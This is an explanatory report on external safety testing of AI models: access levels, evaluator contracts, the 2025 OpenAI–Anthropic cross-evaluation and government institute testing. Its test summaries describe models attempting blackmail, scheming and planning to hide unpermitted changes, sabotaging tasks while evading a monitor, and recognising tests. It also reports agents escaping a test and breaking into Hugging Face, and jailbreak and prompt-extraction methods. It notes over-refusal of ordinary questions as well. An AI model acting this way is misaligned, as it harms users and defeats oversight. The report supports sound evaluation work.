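# How AI developers share safety testing, red-teaming and specialised hardware without merging

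## What developers share, and why they stay separate companies

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large general-purpose models. They depend on other organisations for a good deal of their work. Outside specialists and government institutes test their models for dangerous abilities, and rival developers have sometimes tested each other's. Much of their computing runs on chips that other companies designed. The organisations mostly stay separate, and a contract, licence or access agreement sets out what each will let the other see and do. These agreements also set out what the testers may tell the public.

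AI developers share access to models, skill in testing them, and computing hardware. Access can be as little as a login, which the developer can revoke in a minute. Testing skill is harder to share because only a few people know which questions to ask a model and how to tell a real weakness from a fluke. Hardware is the most expensive of the three, and a developer that has built its systems around one kind of chip can't quickly switch to another.

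Much of the testing is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses before others do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from expert probing. For the probing, OpenAI had specialists devise their own biological scenarios, work through them with the model, and score how much its guidance would help an expert or a novice.

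Those specialists used a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. A commercial model refuses many dangerous questions, and filters around it block others. If a tester asks how to culture a pathogen and the model refuses, the tester learns that the refusal works today, but not whether the model could have given a useful answer. So developers sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version, trained without the refusals, or switch the filters off. The drawback is that a malicious tester could use the same version to help with a cyberattack, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

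### The forms of agreement

Seven kinds of arrangement cover most of what developers do, and a single pair of companies may have several of them running at once.

| Form | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual access | Two developers open their models to each other's testers | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
| Memorandum with a government body | A public institute tests models before and after release | OpenAI and Anthropic with the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 |
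| Service contract | An outside evaluator does agreed testing, often for a fee | OpenAI and its outside evaluators |
| Embedded placement | An evaluator's staff work inside the developer's offices or systems for weeks or months | METR, a nonprofit evaluator, at Anthropic |
| Licence | The owner of a technology lets another company use it; a non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to license it to others | Groq, a chip designer, and Nvidia |
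| Rental of computing capacity | A developer pays for time on chips it doesn't own | Anthropic on Google's TPUs, chips designed for AI |
| Minority investment | One company buys a stake in another without taking control | Google in Anthropic |

The labels give little indication of how much a tester will see. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* describes the 2024 memoranda as giving the institute a framework for access to new models. That leaves open what the institute can examine, which depends on the level of access.

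### One test at four levels of access

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model deceives people, meaning that it tells them things it would correctly call false in other circumstances. The test can establish quite different things depending on the evaluator's level of access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguished four levels, which later papers have largely kept.

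With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this access is the necessary minimum because it shows how the actual system behaves in practice. To test for lying, the evaluator can pick questions that the model demonstrably answers correctly, add pressure, such as a threatened shutdown or an instruction to please a customer, and check whether the answer changes. A lie caught this way is solid evidence, but finding none proves much less, because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs and a developer that knows the test questions can patch the answers to them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also warns that standard tests may fail to reveal deception if a model can tell a test from real use. In that case, black-box results no longer show how the system behaves in practice.

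Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, or some of its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it computes a reply). Papers disagree about how to classify access to the chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count it as grey-box. The chain-of-thought is useful because the evaluator can compare it with the answer. OpenAI reports that reading these traces let outside assessors spot scheming and sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. But the traces are still text that the model produces, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites early evidence that monitoring them can lead models to cheat at tasks in less visible ways.

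In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much the activations add. They used four open-weight language models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and transcripts in which each model either answered honestly or lied on instruction. For each model they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to tell the lies from the honest replies. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

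With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. Access to one hidden layer raised the average to 0.98, and with that layer, 100 transcripts were enough to reach 0.92. Further layers added almost nothing on average, although one model, Mistral, kept improving. If this carries over to the developers' own models, an evaluator could get most of the benefit from a single layer's activations while the developer kept the other layers private.

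The same probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With every layer available, they averaged 0.67 on these, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. In one setting, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models scored no better than chance. An evaluator looking for deception in a new model doesn't know in advance what kind to expect, so 0.67 is probably the better guide.

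White-box access means full access to the internals, including the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It lets the evaluator alter the model as well as inspect it, for example by retraining it slightly to see whether a dormant behaviour surfaces, or by changing its activations to provoke one. These are the most powerful tools, but there is limited evidence that they work in realistic conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to work out, without being told, which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Several techniques that read the internals looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the game was over and they knew the answers, and they say this is not strong evidence that the techniques would succeed in a blind test.

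Outside-the-box access covers resources beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code, the developer's own test results and its staff. An evaluator with this access can investigate why a model deceives. They might find that the training rewarded it for sounding sure of itself, or that an engineer noticed the problem months ago. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a team with access to the weights and the training data uncovered an objective that the experimenters had hidden in a model, while a team with only black-box access failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of them made the difference.

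Deeper access is not always worth seeking. When Goyal and colleagues used their probes to estimate whether a model treats two groups of people differently on average, extra queries helped a lot but extra access barely helped, because the outputs already contain the answer, which is not the case for deception.

### How little access evaluators have had

*Frontier AI Auditing* has the fullest account of the access evaluators had at the start of 2026. Its several dozen contributors come largely from evaluation organisations and universities, and they want a profession of AI auditors who check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. They report that most evaluators had the same access as any paying customer. A small group got early or privileged access, usually still black-box. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation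 of how the developer had trained the model. Some pilots included the chain-of-thought, but this access tended to be brief and was sometimes only a set of static examples.

Everyday working conditions for testers were also poor. Brundage and colleagues list tight limits on the number of queries, models that changed in the middle of a test, and providers that swapped in a weaker version at busy times without saying so. Tests rarely lasted more than a few weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about one week. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

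Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence a sceptical outsider can place in an audit. The lowest takes weeks and uses black-box access plus a little internal information. They think the best current audits reach only this level. The second takes months and adds grey-box access and staff interviews. The third takes years and uses white-box access, and the highest is meant to detect a company that is trying to deceive its auditor. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

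According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, but no access to the model's architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators work on narrower terms, according to the same report.

### Building, buying or contracting

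A developer that needs testing done can hire testers, buy a firm that employs them, or contract out the work.

Hiring its own testers lets a developer keep its secrets in-house, and for some work it is the only practical choice. OpenAI wanted to know the worst that somebody could do by retraining its open-weight model gpt-oss. The experiment needed equipment that few outside the large developers have, so OpenAI ran it and had outsiders review the method. But specialists are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated outside safety testing has a few hundred full-time staff in total, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception. The UK's AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Keeping a virologist, a hacker and an expert on deception on the payroll for a few busy weeks before each release is expensive,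 and their findings still come from people whose employer wants the model released. Governments face a similar choice. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute picked the data company Scale AI to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports Scale's argument that governments would otherwise spend time and money building their own testing infrastructure, which is a real expense even though Scale had a service to promote.

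A developer that buys an evaluator gets its staff but loses much of what made them valuable, because the evaluator is no longer independent when it reports on its owner. Rival developers would also be foolish to give it their unreleased models. The buyer ends up with a good internal team, and everyone else has one fewer outside evaluator. Independence matters less for chip companies, where the obstacles to a merger are the price and the chance that competition authorities will review it.

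Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independence. Arthur Andersen was a separate firm when it audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but Brundage and colleagues note that Enron was paying it $27 million for consulting alongside $25 million for the audit. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an embedded evaluator raises a similar concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic funds the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

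One problem with contracting, which leaves the evaluator outside the company, is leakage. Even a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. The usual remedies are confidentiality agreements, company-owned laptops and logs of who looked at what. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that hide code and data even from the machine's owner, may one day help. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) also suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator may join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on certain senior US bank examiners. They add that an evaluator under strong restrictions could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to go straight to a rival.

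The other problem is dependence. An evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, which gives it a reason to judge the current one leniently. A developer that rents chips depends in turn on its supplier's prices and delivery dates, and the supplier may also be a competitor, as Google is to Anthropic.

### What each party wants

Developers want to hear about problems before they become expensive. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Developers also want a credible outsider to vouch for them to customers and governments, without losing trade secrets or missing a release date. Evaluators want access, time, steady money and the right to publish what they find, including an account of what they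 were not allowed to check. Hardware suppliers want large, long-term orders and control over their designs. The public mostly wants to know whether the safety claims are true. In American polling that Brundage and colleagues cite, respondents preferred independent experts to companies assessing themselves, and even to direct testing by government. But the public isn't a party to any of these agreements and learns only what the parties agree to disclose.

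Five questions show how a particular agreement divides things up between them.

1. Who gets access to what? An announcement of "access" may mean a login for a week or a desk for months.
2. Who pays? Money can come from the developer, from a government or from philanthropy, and an evaluator that pays its own way has less to lose by annoying the developer.
3. Who may publish? A developer may have to approve the whole report, or may only have the right to remove specified secrets from it.
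4. Who settles disputes? The two sides can easily disagree about whether a passage is a trade secret or an embarrassment, and somebody has to decide.
5. Who can end the arrangement, and when? Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an embedded assessment before the findings come out.

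## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models that the other had already released. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) described this as a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition. Both companies published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) covers OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's Claude models. Newer models have since superseded all six that were tested, so the scores are out of date. The reports are still useful because they describe in unusual detail how the testing worked and what went wrong.

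### The set-up

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer straight away, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out a chain-of-thought before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can do either. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

Each company tested the other's models through its API (application programming interface), the connection any paying customer's software uses to send inputs to a model and receive replies. This was close to black-box access, except that each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would otherwise have blocked the tests. The models could still refuse requests, as they had been trained to do. The results describe the models alone, not products such as ChatGPT, which add their own instructions and filters.

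OpenAI could read Claude's chain-of-thought and quoted it at length, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that relies on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with Anthropic's testing software. Before publishing, the companies exchanged results to catch mistakes in how each had used the other's models.

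### What Anthropic found

Most of Anthropic's results came from an automated auditor, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 that was given one of 250 starting instructions. The auditor played the user and made up the setting and the contents of any files that the tested model opened. Another copy of Opus 4 read each conversation and scored it for particular behaviours, usually without being told which model had produced it. The scores were averaged over roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warn that only clear differences between models are meaningful, because the absolute scores depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of starting instructions.

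The models differed clearly in how they handled misuse. Anthropic's auditor could set a system prompt, the standing instructions a customer gives a model before a conversation begins. When this prompt encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated users who wanted to buy nuclear materials on the dark web, plan attacks on sporting events or develop spyware. In most cases a direct request was enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it often helped less fully and needed a more elaborate excuse. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious, yet o3 wrongly refused harmless or defensible requests in only about 4% of these conversations, and Sonnet 4 in under 1%.

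One of the milder cases shows why the scoring needs care. The auditor posed as a partner in a wealth-management firm and planted a file with instructions to put every client in riskier portfolios with higher fees. GPT-4.1 then drew up a plan for a 68-year-old widow who wanted a steady income. It cut her fixed-income investments from 45% to 15% and put 55% of her money into shares, including leveraged funds and crypto. In its summary, Claude put the rise in annual fees at over three percentage points. But the quoted fees rose from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2%, an increase of 1.6 to 2.2 points. GPT-4.1 reached three points only by adding projected performance fees. The model behaved badly either way, but the discrepancy matters because Anthropic relied on summaries like this one, alongside its own manual review, to digest thousands of conversations.

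Anthropic also looked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. In the worst cases, models went along with simulated users who appeared delusional, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. They typically suggested getting help at first, then became encouraging after the user ignored the suggestion for a few turns. With a system prompt that emphasised empathy, even o3 sided with a simulated cancer patient who believed that an oncologist was poisoning them. It kept giving advice on how to document the evidence as the story grew to include organised crime and several murders.

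Other tests used scenarios that Anthropic's researchers had written by hand. In one that gives a model an opportunity for blackmail, o3 attempted it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with those of other models. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task while a second model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. The Claude models succeeded at this sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to its own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps and so probably made o3 and o4-mini perform worse.

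The automated auditor had a similar problem. Anthropic had designed its text format for tool use with Claude in mind, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations, such as writing that they were using a tool and then stopping. Anthropic gave no figures for deception and self-preservation because the auditor often failed to set up those scenarios properly and the judge had trouble following them.

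Anthropic then ran 50 investigations of each model with a different auditor, which used Sonnet 4 and chose what to look for. This auditor also found OpenAI's models somewhat easier to misuse, but o3 did no better than the Claude models this time. o3's earlier good results therefore depended partly on which auditor was used.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested whether Claude follows the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put the system prompt above the user when they conflict. In one test, the system prompt contains a password and the user tries to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. In one of the Claude models' odd failures, Opus 4 recognised the trick and decided not to reveal the password, but then printed it while explaining that the user's message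 didn't match it.

The Claude models also did best in tests where a user spent several turns trying to get a model to break its system prompt. This result slightly overstates their resistance, because OpenAI's red-teamers had written the conversations by finding what worked on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude word for word.

Claude did less well on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways and had an automated grader score the replies. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Rephrasing questions in the past tense worked best against the Claude models. Both answered a question about the most effective ways to promote racism when it asked what had worked "in the past", though they added that the history was for education.

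When OpenAI's staff read the replies themselves, they concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the grader. In one prompt, a landlord asked how to keep out old people, disabled people and families with babies without admitting it. Sonnet 4 flatly refused, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants and explained what fair-housing law requires, but the grader marked this reply as a failure.

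In another jailbreak test, the models had to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer. Prompts announcing that the model had won "Tutor of the Month" and could break the rules for a day failed against every model. A calm claim to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching worked on all but one. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better here than Opus 4 with reasoning on, although reasoning models usually did best in the exercise as a whole.

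The companies' models differed most in how they handled uncertainty. OpenAI asked factual questions with web browsing switched off to test whether the models would hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact). The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and gave more correct answers and more false ones. On short questions with a single right answer, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so Claude's extra refusals didn't make its answers more reliable. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and got only 25% of the rest right.

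Whether that makes Claude worse depends on whether the user can check its answers. Users who can may prefer a model that always tries, while others are probably better off with a refusal. Anthropic found o3 too ready to refuse security work, and OpenAI found Claude too ready to refuse general knowledge questions. A company that tested only one of these areas would get a misleading picture of how cautious a model is.

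OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 scenarios that it had designed with Apollo Research, and ran each one 100 times. In one scenario, a model can get access to a restricted tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI's o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates overall. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average rate below 25% for every model. There was almost no difference between the two companies' models, and Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning turned on.

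When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this explicitly in its chain-of-thought. Opus 4 tended to plan the same thing without calling it deception, and in one run it planned an explanation that "minimizes direct admission" of changes it had no permission to make. A monitor that searched for stated intentions to lie would catch o3 more easily than Opus 4. Both models also sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test.

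### Why the scores don't rank the companies

Both companies warn against using the results to rank the models. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had more access to Claude and more experience with it, and wanted only a broad impression of which behaviours were present. OpenAI gives the same reasons for not attempting an exact comparison, and cautions against sweeping claims.

The tests didn't consistently favour the models of the company that ran them, so a reader can't correct the results by assuming that they did. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by attacking its own models, which made the tests harder for those models than for Claude. Anthropic had written its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, which probably helped OpenAI's models, but its tool-use software put them at a disadvantage. Both companies also credited their competitor's strengths. Anthropic found o3 and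 o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at resolving conflicts between the system prompt and the user.

This mismatch makes the ranking unreliable, but it is also the main reason to have a rival test a model. Developers know the weak points they have already attacked, and a rival tests for different ones.

### What a second set of tests adds

As an invented example, suppose a new model has 100 serious failures. The developer's own tests miss 40 of them, and a rival's tests miss 50. The number of failures that get past both companies depends on whether they miss the same ones.

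| How the misses relate | The rival finds, of the 40 that the developer missed | Failures that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 20 |
| Partly overlapping | 10 | 30 |
| Fully overlapping | 0 | 40 |

If the misses are independent, the rival's tests have the same 50% chance of missing a failure whether or not the developer found it. Both sets of tests then miss the same 20 of the 100 failures (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the misses overlap completely, the rival still finds 50 failures, but the developer already knew about all of them. The number missed by both could be lower than 20 if the rival's tests are strongest where the developer's are weakest.

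The useful figure is therefore how many of the rival's findings were new to the developer, but neither company published it for 2025. Their published comments suggest a good deal of overlap. OpenAI reports that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had already seen internally that reasoning models did best. It singled out whistleblowing, spirituality and bizarre behaviour as more unusual areas. In one whistleblowing test, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought, found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times more water per person than the slums, and emailed journalists about it. It did so only after the auditor had planted a file of press contacts. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's tests gave it new evidence about robustness and instruction following.

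The two companies are likely to share blind spots for other reasons too. Both relied heavily on artificial scenarios and on automated graders that make mistakes. They also draw on some of the same people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who used to do research at OpenAI. The most serious shared weakness is probably that models are learning to recognise tests, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan describes in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). When they do, both companies' tests can fail together, and testing by the rival adds very little.

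### The dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude

Between the testing and the publication, the two companies had a dispute over OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude. Anthropic cut off that access at the end of July 2025, according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety, The American Bazaar reported.

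Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". TechCrunch's *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to its Claude models* explains that those terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing services. OpenAI's spokesperson described its use as "industry standard" and called Anthropic's decision to cut off its access disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports OpenAI's position that the access was for benchmarking and safety improvements. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

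That exception is hard to apply. If OpenAI asks Claude to write a difficult program, it can use the answer to help assess Claude's capability and safety, but also to learn what its own next model has to beat. Under ordinary commercial terms, Anthropic could decide by itself which purpose counted and withdraw access. A dedicated contract could define safety testing in advance, and the two companies tried to write one the following year.

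### The draft contract of 2026

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed on 21 September 2026 that the two companies had been in talks. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS, the companies and their lawyers had worked early that year to finalise a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would keep the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* notes that the draft excluded unreleased models.

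These terms are close to what the companies did in 2025. The testers would again have seen only models already on sale, so any danger they found would already have reached customers. The rule on data makes sense as protection against copying, but it could hinder the testing. A tester's evidence is the record of the model's answers. If that record counts as the other company's data, the tester can't recheck a suspicious answer later or show it to anyone who doubts the finding.

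Other outlets soon gave conflicting accounts of the talks' status. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* said the companies were reportedly negotiating. The headline of *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, described the talks as current, but the article placed them earlier in the year. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had quietly abandoned the deal, quoting a podcast's summary of the coverage that said they had done so "for unknown reasons".

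All of these accounts appear to be based on The Information's report, which supports neither version. Its source, a person with direct knowledge of the talks, said it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. SBS reports that both companies declined to comment.

By December 2026 neither company had announced a signed agreement to test the other's models. OpenAI signed with four independent evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and none of them is a rival developer. Anthropic chose METR and also approached Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI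 Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but that is much vaguer than a contract to test models. A confidential contract is possible but seems unlikely, because both companies were under pressure to show that outsiders were checking their work and had good reason to publicise one. The best guess is that their lawyers came close to an agreement but the companies did not sign it.

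### Musk's proposal for review before release

In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, proposed that competing developers review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk also wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security.

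He gave more detail in mid-September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies let competitors run a set of tests on their models instead of assessing their own. He conceded that this might not be perfect but thought it far more likely to find problems. He said xAI's competitors had not accepted the idea.

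Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", as Ehsan reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has instead supported Amodei's plan to place independent evaluators inside each company.

Testing before release would make a warning much more useful, because the developer could still fix the model or hold it back. It would also require showing a competitor an unfinished product, which the draft contract between OpenAI and Anthropic was written to avoid.

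### Are rivals good testers?

Rival developers have the specialists, software and computing power that many outside evaluators lack. They have built similar models and seen them go wrong. Unlike paid evaluators, they don't depend on the tested company for their next contract. Bowman and colleagues add that no single team can explore all the ways to design test scenarios.

One objection is that the tester could copy the model through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ehsan points out that a tester's queries produce the outputs needed for this. The worry seems much stronger for an unreleased model than for one already on sale, since a rival could collect the latter's outputs as a customer, although commercial terms may forbid it. A promise not to retain data would help, but the other company would have trouble checking that the tester had complied.

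The tester would also learn where a competitor's product fails, which could be worth a lot of money in 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI benchmarking company Arena, calling the rivalry "all-out war". Both companies filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and some banks advising both companies set up internal barriers to stop information leaking between their teams. Readers would find it hard to trust a damaging safety report published just before a competitor's share sale, even if it were accurate.

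Two rivals that each need a good report could also go easy on one another, and then both advertise that an outsider had tested their models. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers certifying each other could make it harder for smaller companies to compete without improving safety much. The 2025 reports offer some reassurance, because both companies published results that were unflattering to their own models. But those models were already on sale, so no release depended on the findings.

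Legal liability would give a rival's safety warning real force, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason not to invite one. Musk has said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised the alarm, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that voluntary testing is unstable because the first developers to join build up a written record of known risks, which those who stay out avoid. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that advantage. According to SBS, Amodei also worries that cooperation between leading developers could breach antitrust law.

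Bowman and colleagues expected exercises like this to remain a "small part" of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and often need expertise in unfamiliar models. The tool errors that OpenAI's models made in Anthropic's software illustrate the need for that expertise. Bowman's group preferred to publish tests that anyone can run, as Anthropic has done with SHADE-Arena. Publishing tests scales better, but it also allows developers to prepare their models for the questions. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standard software, which it thought government institutes could help with. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic were keener to repeat the exercise, and both wanted more joint testing, on more subjects and on future models (TechBriefly, 2025).

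Rivals seem most useful for occasional tests of models already released, because fewer secrets are at risk and a fresh set of tests may find something new. They are a poor choice to judge whether a competitor should release its next model, because they profit from a delay.

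## Government institutes test models before release

A government institute has no competing model to sell, so developers show it things they would not show each other. The draft contract between OpenAI and Anthropic excluded unreleased models, but both companies share such models with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither institute can force a developer to cooperate, and in September 2026 it emerged that AISI also needed the White House's cooperation.

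### Who has agreed to what

The American agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do and usually aren't legally binding. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reports that the two agreements covered access to new models before and after public release.

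Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers with announced agreements to five. By then CAISI had also rewritten the first two agreements. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said they were "ongoing", with updated memoranda. MeriTalk reports that the new terms reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In June, Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, and officials were emailing the company to press for one, according to CNA's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon.

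The main public source for the terms is a short NIST press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. They allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government may take part. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

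The announcement omits most of the terms a lawyer would look for, including how many days CAISI gets with a model, whether its testers can inspect the weights or the training data, and who pays for the computing. It also doesn't specify whether a developer can block publication or how either side can withdraw.

A presidential order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only the companies that might take part would see the framework. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all sent people to Washington to review the draft. The White House finalised it that month but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Outsiders therefore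 can't tell what the government tests for, or what it would do about a bad result.

AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, also relies on developers' consent. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the developers whose unreleased models it tests. AISI has published much more than CAISI about how it tests models, so its work better shows what happens after a developer hands one over.

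### How a test runs

An institute first decides which version of a model to test. AISI has tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's models with their cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers are filters that block dangerous hacking requests, so the results show what the models can do without that protection. Someone who stole the weights would also have the models without it.

The testers then set the model a series of tasks. AISI has 95 narrow ones at four levels of difficulty, each of which tests a single skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Its 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, used this set. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the share of expert-level tasks that each model solved on average:

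| Model | Expert-level tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The gap of under three points between the top two probably means little, but the 19-point jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is more striking.

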